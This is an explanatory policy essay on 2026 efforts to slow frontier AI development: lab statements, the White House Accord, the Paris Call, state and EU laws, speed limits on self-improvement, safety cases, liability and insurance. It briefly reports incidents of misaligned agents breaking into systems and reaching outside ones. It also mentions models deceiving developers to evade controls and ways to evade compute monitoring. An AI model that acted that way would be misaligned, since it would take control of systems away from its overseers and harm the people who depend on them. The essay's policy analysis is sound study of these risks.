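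Park reports in *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development* that Sam Altman complained at the time that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause." Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because models then were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, however, both men were calling for a slower pace.

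### Asking for the option to slow

Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had each said earlier in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone, Semafor reported. On June 4 Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if its rivals did, but only once systems existed to check compliance. Labs in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions and settle what would start a pause, what would end it and who would judge disputes.

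Anthropic promised research on these systems and meetings with policymakers and other labs. It did not offer to pause first, because it thought pausing alone would mainly change which lab was ahead. Daily Sabah reported that observers widely regarded Anthropic's condition as nearly impossible to meet soon.

The day before, OpenAI had argued instead that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" should determine the rules (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development*). On June 8 it moved closer to Anthropic's position by proposing an international organization that could coordinate action between countries, "including slowing frontier development when needed." The same plan listed building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, so the company was proposing a way to slow the kind of progress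 it was also working to speed up.

The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. Its signers wanted the US government to back "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing. They did not ask any company to slow down, nor did they promise to slow their own work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to wanted the ability to arrange a pause later, but did not want one now.

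The list of names grew quickly. A copy that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on the first day had 1,134 signatures, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. By August 2 there were 1,324, including that of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz quotes a count by employer from the first evening:

| Employer | Signatures | Share of staff listed on LinkedIn |
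|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Senior people signed at a much higher rate than these shares suggest, though Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX's AI arm was missing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. In its endorsement, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future."

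Mowshowitz thinks the drafters won so much support by asking only for preparation, avoiding the word "pause" and not spelling out the danger of human extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of that danger, accused them of "softpedaling" for these same choices. He objected, for example, to the claim that society "may need" more time. The wording also limits what readers can infer from the signatures, since an employee could sign whether they wanted a slowdown that week or doubted that one would ever be necessary.

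There was agreement on the principle of a coordinated slowdown, but not on what to do next. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August and Anthropic did not, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the two labs might end up on different release schedules.

### Nine hours in September

The tone changed after OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his warning against continuing at maximum speed, adding that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed what is at stake. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern." On September 8, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward self-improving AI. Axios reported that his colleague Evan Hubinger defended Anthropic's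 intentions but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been contributing much more to its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might attempt. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

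1. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, who also report incidents and examine how it trains models, not only the finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

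Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, and called on governments to require it of the other labs. But a lab can admit evaluators and still train as fast as before, so the slowdown depends on the second and third steps, which Anthropic could not commit to alone.

The second step would also allow only a limited slowdown. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. He puts that lead at 12 months at most, so even perfect cooperation among American labs would give him only the lower end of the extra year or two he wants, and the rest would depend on the Chinese government.

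Three rivals responded that day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. At half past twelve, Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier. That evening, Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Only Altman made a commitment like Anthropic's, promising that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026). Within a week, the exchange had become the main evidence in the subscribers' antitrust suit.

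David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the episode was a bid for favorable regulation or an election stunt. By September 15, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for Congress. He said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be," because monitoring and safety cases are costly.

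OpenAI has to do little to meet that definition. The monitoring it introduced in August was already slowing its research, so the company was pacing itself in Altman's sense before he promised to. Outsiders also cannot check the promise by watching releases, since they do not know how fast OpenAI would have gone otherwise.

### Two agreements without a speed limit

The White House gave its answer on September 29. Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he had ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" that day. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed for their companies, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. The sixth signer was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the labs many of their chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'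 Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover hacking as well as biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
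4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no legal requirements, though it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

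The third layer is a weaker version of Amodei's first step, because an auditor who visits to test the controls sees less than an evaluator with a desk and a company laptop. The regular meetings cover part of his second step, the common standards. But the four layers don't limit the rate of progress or set a level of danger at which training must stop, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. Zuckerberg could therefore sign the Accord two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. Huang could sign too, although a long pause in training would probably cost Nvidia sales.

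The fourth layer may still have some effect, because a board committee that ignored an alarming audit would create evidence for a lawsuit over its duty of oversight.

The second agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, was international. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, although both companies had signed Trump's Accord.

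Shared alerts could be useful in a future pause, but a signatory that receives one can continue its work, whereas *Coordinated Pausing* would require it to stop related work. Google is not a signatory, so an alert might also never reach one of the labs closest to building the same model.

### What the labs did next

By their conduct after September 12, the labs continued to release models while two of them delayed some training:

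| Date in 2026 | Lab | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Paused the training of its most capable models, but released GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| September 29 | OpenAI | Presented a personal assistant and other products on the day of the Accord |
| October 28 | Google | Opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users |
| November | Anthropic | Postponed its next pretraining run until January |
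| November 9 | Anthropic | Introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the day of the Paris Call |
| November 18 | Google | Released Gemini 4 Neon |

Google's releases are the hardest to reconcile with its public statements. Gemini 4 Neon was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Hassabis had endorsed only the direction of Amodei's essay, so Google broke no promise. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

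Releases are a poor measure of pacing, though, because labs trained many of these models before September. The pace of progress is more relevant, and it had not visibly slowed. In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. On November 20 the evaluator METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months for its largely software-based tasks. This measure also lags behind decisions about training, so any effect of Anthropic's postponed run will appear in 2027 at the earliest.

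The training delays were real restraint, but both followed the labs' own incidents, so they are hard to credit to the calls for coordination. Amodei had urged every lab to act as though the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, so his essay may have made Anthropic's delay more likely. But neither lab made its halt depend on a rival's, and Google, Meta and SpaceX did not announce matching halts.

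Embedded evaluators are the clearest new commitment from September, but there is little evidence on them. Anthropic's October prospectus suggests that its promise still stood, but not that anyone had started work. METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, had already investigated OpenAI's break-in during the summer. Unlike an investigation of one incident, continuing access would let evaluators notice the next problem before it became public.

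### Whose interests would a slowdown serve?

Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argue a slowdown negotiated by the leading labs would lock in those labs' lead. Safety rules can also favor large companies directly. An audit costing $100 million a year would take 0.2 percent of revenue at a lab with $50 billion in sales, but 20 percent at one with $500 million. Companies that rely on cheap open models worry that a strict regime might restrict these models, since many of the best ones are Chinese.

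Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, replies that he agrees with it and believes that everyone he knows who signed is sincere (O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). But Gavin Baker, a technology investor who opposes concentrating control of AI, thinks Amodei means what he writes and would still profit from his proposals. A better test than sincerity is which companies a rule would slow. If it applied only to the few labs at the frontier, smaller rivals could catch up, but if it also stopped those rivals, it would protect the leaders.

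Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quoted in June, proposed a rule that a leading lab could not use to protect itself. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard does not want a slowdown. He proposed the rule to show that Anthropic was doing the opposite by using its best model to build the next one. The rule would not stop frontier progress for long, because a rival could soon pass the leader. Still, it would require the leader to give up an advantage that Anthropic has mostly declined to give up. Anthropic has taken a small step in Howard's direction by waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in such research.

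The timing of the warnings also invited suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock listing days before its June essay. OpenAI's filing also coincided with its call for a possible slowdown. Claiming that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous can help advertise it, but a call to develop it more slowly is less attractive to investors. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reported that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's September essay.

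Altman then postponed OpenAI's listing, saying that the company had too much safety work to do, although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors that month. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public." The listing probably made a short pause easier for Anthropic to afford, so it does not prove bad faith. It does show that Anthropic was unwilling to delay its commercial plans as well as its training.

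The US government's main objection is that China could pull ahead in AI, in which case, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "nothing else matters." Martin adds an economic reason for reluctance, since forecasters expect spending on AI infrastructure to reach as much as 2.5 percent of US output in 2027. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, replies that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start. Anthropic cites the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as evidence that rivals can verify each other's restraint. It concedes that such verification systems took decades to build and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

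Fear of China is a much stronger objection to a long slowdown than to a short one. If every American lab had copied Anthropic's six-week delay and Chinese labs had lost no time, the delay would have used up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a twelve-month one. A year's delay would have used up either lead. That fear is therefore a good reason to want an agreement with Beijing before a long pause, but a weak reason for American labs to refuse a joint pause of a few weeks.

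Karpf mainly objects that the companies would choose their own rules. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. The evaluators would work beside people who earn far more, and many would eventually apply for jobs at the lab. Olson reports that skeptics already distrust METR because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

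Amodei can answer that he asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. OpenAI's reply is weaker. It supported mandatory national safety requirements in September, but the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that it had also worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A company may reasonably prefer one national rule to many local ones, but Congress had passed no such rule, and the president had just told the companies to police themselves. In November Amodei proposed legislation, going further than the Accord he had signed.

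## Which laws and liabilities could change the incentives?

A law that binds every lab reduces what any one of them gains by racing while the others wait. Inspections give a lab better reason to believe that its rivals have stopped, and liability moves part of the cost of a disaster from the public to the company that caused it. Most of the rules in force at the end of 2026 are weaker. They require labs to disclose what they are doing but let them decide whether to continue.

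### The rules in force

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives these voluntary documents some legal force. But a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The fine is also tiny for a company like Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

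New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows SB 53 closely but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups both laws with Illinois' SB 315 as transparency legislation. He argued in June 2026 that it was time for binding rules.

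The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe, and can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a lab with $68 billion in revenue.

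Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the European Commission has little power over a model that stays in an American data center.

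| Rule | State in December 2026 | Can officials stop a release? | Can they stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | No |
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August | Yes, in Europe | Not directly |
| US export controls | In force | Yes, where foreigners would get access | No |

The last row contains the only rule known to have forced a frontier lab to withdraw a model. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department required export licenses for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The same month, an executive order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. The suspension was therefore based on a trade law that sets no safety standard for AI.

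### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's outline for a federal law, published on November 30, 2026, applies only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five elements:

1. Labs assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.
2. A government agency, or outside testers it licenses, tests the models and can block a release or a training run.
3. Embedded evaluators check that safety practices work as the lab describes.
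4. A speed limit restricts how soon a new model can help to build its successor.
5. Capability thresholds hold back models whose safeguards have not kept up.

In June he had asked only for the power to block or reverse releases, modeled on aviation safety. The power to block training is new. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the second and fifth elements together come close to a license to train.

The speed limit is a legal version of Anthropic's waiting period before a new frontier model can help with research on its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, although Anthropic has adopted only 14. During its own waiting period, Anthropic can use the model for safety and security work from the start.

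Suppose a lab needs 90 days to develop its next model with its newest model's help, and works two-thirds as fast with the previous one. Each day of waiting then costs a third of a day:

| Waiting period | Extra time for each new model | Progress lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 18 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | about 2 months |
| 90 days | 30 days | about 3 months |

The wait delays research more as AI does more of it. If the newest model tripled the speed of work, a 90-day wait would add 60 days. If each model must wait before it helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year, and a 90-day wait allows at most four. A 14-day wait would therefore do little against a rapid runaway process, though Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen it.

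A common waiting period also makes coming first less valuable, because the leader cannot immediately use its new model to pull further ahead. A lab that waits alone lets its rivals use their new models to gain ground. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

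Labs could evade the limit in several ways. A lab could use an unfinished version of the model before training officially ends, or release a series of improvements, each too small to count as significant. Research labeled as safety work can produce methods that also raise capabilities. And if the rule covered only a model's developer, a competitor could buy access on the day of release and use the model for its own research.

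### Thresholds and safety cases

For the fifth element, Amodei now prefers blocking any model that reaches a certain capability without matching safety and security. In September, he had considered both this and a limit on the computing power that labs spend on capability research. Such a limit would restrict careful and careless labs alike, while a capability threshold would let the lab that solves the safety problem first proceed first, giving labs a competitive reason to do safety research.

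It can be hard to measure whether a lab has crossed a legal limit, and measurement problems were part of the reason Anthropic gave up its old thresholds. METR estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress 1.97 times. If the legal limit were a doubling, whether a lab had to stop could depend on a difference of 1.5 percent, which is well within the uncertainty of such an estimate.

A regulator could avoid relying on a single number by requiring a safety case before each major training run or release. Approval might work like this:

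1. The lab sets out why the work is safe enough, with its evidence and assumptions.
2. Independent reviewers look for gaps and try to break the safeguards.
3. The regulator approves a specific run or release, with conditions.
4. The lab monitors the assumptions, and approval lapses if one of them fails.

The fourth step would have applied in OpenAI's September incident, when an assumption in the company's safety case failed. Permission for the run would have lapsed without anyone at OpenAI having to decide to stop it.

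But a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard. Reviewers of AI would face a harder task, since nobody has shown how to prove that a very capable model is aligned. A regulator might then approve nothing, or accept weak arguments to avoid stopping the industry.

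In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026), Mingdong He argues that the law should prohibit dangerous conduct instead of licensing developers. He accepts prior approval for medicines but not for frontier AI research, and cites evidence from European privacy law that compliance costs large companies relatively less. Requiring approval only from the few largest labs would spare smaller companies the expense, but only until one of them caught up with the largest.

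OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei. They want shared limits on how capable AI can be relative to people, with the limits rising only as developers prove that their safeguards work. Parekh points out that they specify no role for government and no means of enforcement, so a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would still have reason to break the limits.

### What Congress is considering

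The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July 2026. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, receive incident reports and license outside verifiers. Reportable incidents would include theft of a model's weights, loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

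The official would have 180 days to write the main rules. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks that AI can complete would roughly triple in that time. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. This power would be useful in an emergency but would hardly affect the race beforehand, because a lab could keep going until the order arrived. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that officials must know what evidence justifies an order and whether the shutdown procedure works.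 In November, California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for a broad federal safety law, but neither had become law by early December.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Londono expects this divided power to favor a light-touch law (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). A weak federal law could also replace stronger state ones. A House draft from June would have blocked some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, as does a coalition of advocacy groups in a September letter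 (published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

### How anyone would know

In an assurance game, a rule helps only if labs believe their rivals are obeying it. Embedded evaluators could read training plans, compare them with what the computers are running and interview staff. To check a waiting period, they would look at which teams had used the new model and for what. In October Anthropic agreed to outside assessment by METR, and Amodei writes that embedded evaluators have begun work at the company. Anthropic can end this arrangement because it is voluntary.

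Monitoring computing power relies less on a lab's cooperation. Large training runs need many specialized chips, which few companies make. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53, would occupy 100,000 chips for about 29 days. Regulators could require chipmakers and data centers to report who controls large clusters, then compare the clusters' power use and activity logs with the runs labs declared. An agreement between states could use similar records to limit the size of training runs.

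Such records are much better at showing that chips are busy than at showing what they are doing. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which can look like serving customers. A lab could also split a training run between sites or rent chips abroad. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability, so a fixed threshold gradually covers fewer of the models that have it. An idea that makes training twice as efficient may come from an experiment too small to show up in a chip register.

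### Making labs pay for harm

Liability gives a lab that expects lawsuits a financial reason to be careful, even if nobody agrees on a safe speed. Victims sue, and a court decides whether the lab must compensate them. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion would earn $4 billion more by releasing a model now than by testing it for another three months. Releasing it now carries a 2 percent chance of an accident that would do $500 billion of harm to outsiders, and the tests would prevent that accident.

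| What the lab pays for | Its payment after an accident | Expected payment | Net gain from releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $4 billion |
| The harm, until its money runs out | $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| All of the harm | $500 billion | $10 billion | −$6 billion |

The lab waits only in the last row. In the second row it is legally responsible for everything but cannot lose more than it has, which economists call being judgment-proof. Anthropic, which began trading at $1.5 trillion, could in theory pay $500 billion, though its shares would presumably collapse after such an accident. If rivals faced the same liability and also waited, the lab would lose less than $4 billion by testing, so the rule would work better as it covered more labs.

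Victims may also fail to prove their case. They would have to trace the harm to a particular model and usually show that its developer was careless. Carelessness is hard to prove if every developer took the same shortcuts. Strict liability would remove the need to prove it. Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, so that a lab pays for some of the larger risk while it still has the money.

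*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that existing legal protections written for makers of conventional weapons may shield AI companies from liability when their models fail in military use. Under Amodei's outline, labs could still be held liable even if they complied with safety regulations.

### Insurance and its limits

Compulsory insurance could partly solve the problem in the second row. A lab would need cover before a large training run or release. The insurer would inspect the lab's precautions and, if they were poor, charge more or refuse cover. The lab would then pay for risk before an accident, when it can still change its plans.

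Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's checks outweigh this effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, therefore recommends a requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages the major developers to form one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Trout would bar a lab from using an insurer that it owns alone, since nobody outside the company would then price its risk.

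A mutual insurer would give each lab a financial interest in the others' safety, much as nuclear plant owners have in each other's. But if five labs shared every loss equally, each would pay only a fifth of the cost of its own accident. The insurer would have to charge careless members more, and competitors might disagree about which members were careless.

A more basic limit is how much money is available. After a large nuclear accident, American reactor owners' private insurance and shared contributions would provide roughly $16 billion, about 3 percent of the $500 billion in the example. Anthropic has warned its investors that even the whole insurance industry might be too small. A government could guarantee the rest, but unless it charged for the guarantee, the public would be subsidizing the risk. Insurance also can't compensate people for a disaster that leaves no one alive to be paid.

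### Sharing the winnings

Labs could also agree in advance to share very large profits. The best-known version, the windfall clause, is a promise to donate part of any profits above a threshold such as 1 percent of the world's economic output. A company owes nothing unless its profits pass the threshold, so making the promise early costs it little.

Donating profits makes winning slightly less attractive, but sharing them with rivals has a larger effect on the incentive to race. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a lab that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0, while each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. Suppose a lab that races alone must pay its rival 1.5. If its rival pauses, a lab then gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 1.5 by pausing. Each lab therefore does better to pause whatever the other does.

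The winner would have a strong incentive to avoid paying, for instance by reinvesting its earnings so that it never reports a profit. A payment for not competing would also alarm antitrust authorities. And companies can drop limits on profit before their profits reach them. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but it replaced the caps with ordinary stock in its 2025 conversion.

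### A suit to stop five companies at once

In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on a California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The plaintiffs want a court order to stop such practices (an injunction) rather than damages. The order could require anything from specific precautions to a halt in developing more capable models.

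Much of the complaint's evidence comes from the companies. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning about insurance. It also lists incidents in which models reached outside systems, and says that OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face break-in only days later.

An injunction against all five would achieve what the labs say they can't do alone, without an agreement between them that antitrust law might forbid. But private plaintiffs under this statute must have lost money or property, although in 2023 the California Supreme Court let an advocacy group count staff time spent responding to a practice as such a loss. The companies can also argue that legislators considered frontier AI when they passed SB 53 and chose to require disclosure, so a judge should not impose something stricter. The plaintiffs can reply that SB 53 never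 declared the conduct lawful.

The case was only weeks old in early December, and no ruling had been reported. It may already discourage labs from describing their risks frankly, because future plaintiffs could quote those descriptions. The AI companies also face legal pressure from the opposite direction, since the subscribers' antitrust suit accuses four of them of agreeing to slow down.

### Would a national rule only move the race?

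American courts and agencies cannot stop a Chinese lab from training a model. If the United States limited its own labs and China did not, the two governments would face the same choice two rival labs face now. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) quotes Trump's case for racing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

How much harm a rule would do depends on the size of the American lead, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months at most. In the example of the speed limit, a 90-day wait set progress back by about three months a year. If Chinese labs did not slow at all, that would use up a six-month lead in two years and a twelve-month lead in four. A 14-day wait would take about ten years to use up even a six-month lead. The objection is therefore weak against a short waiting period, as it is against a short joint pause. It would become stronger if AI took over more of the research, because each day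 of waiting would then mean more lost progress.

If the leading American labs slow down, the labs behind them may slow down too, because they learn from published methods and from querying the leaders' models. Theft would end an American lead faster than caution would, since a Chinese lab that stole the best American model's weights would catch up at once. Time spent on security can therefore protect the lead, and Anthropic says it is using part of its current delay for this. Amodei would also keep restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, which limit how quickly Chinese labs can catch up during an American slowdown.

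China also regulates its developers. It has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023, though mainly to control the content they produce. Open Magazine reports that the Chinese government promotes international cooperation and rejects the idea that AI governance is a contest. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each government learn of a danger that threatens both, but neither has promised to limit the speed of development.

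Congress could make an American speed limit depend on the country's lead over China, for example by shortening the waiting period if a Chinese lab came within three months of the frontier. This would protect the country from falling far behind, but it would have the same weakness as the exceptions for rivals in the labs' own safety frameworks. Labs that wanted to move faster would also have an incentive to exaggerate Chinese progress, so someone other than the labs would have to measure it.
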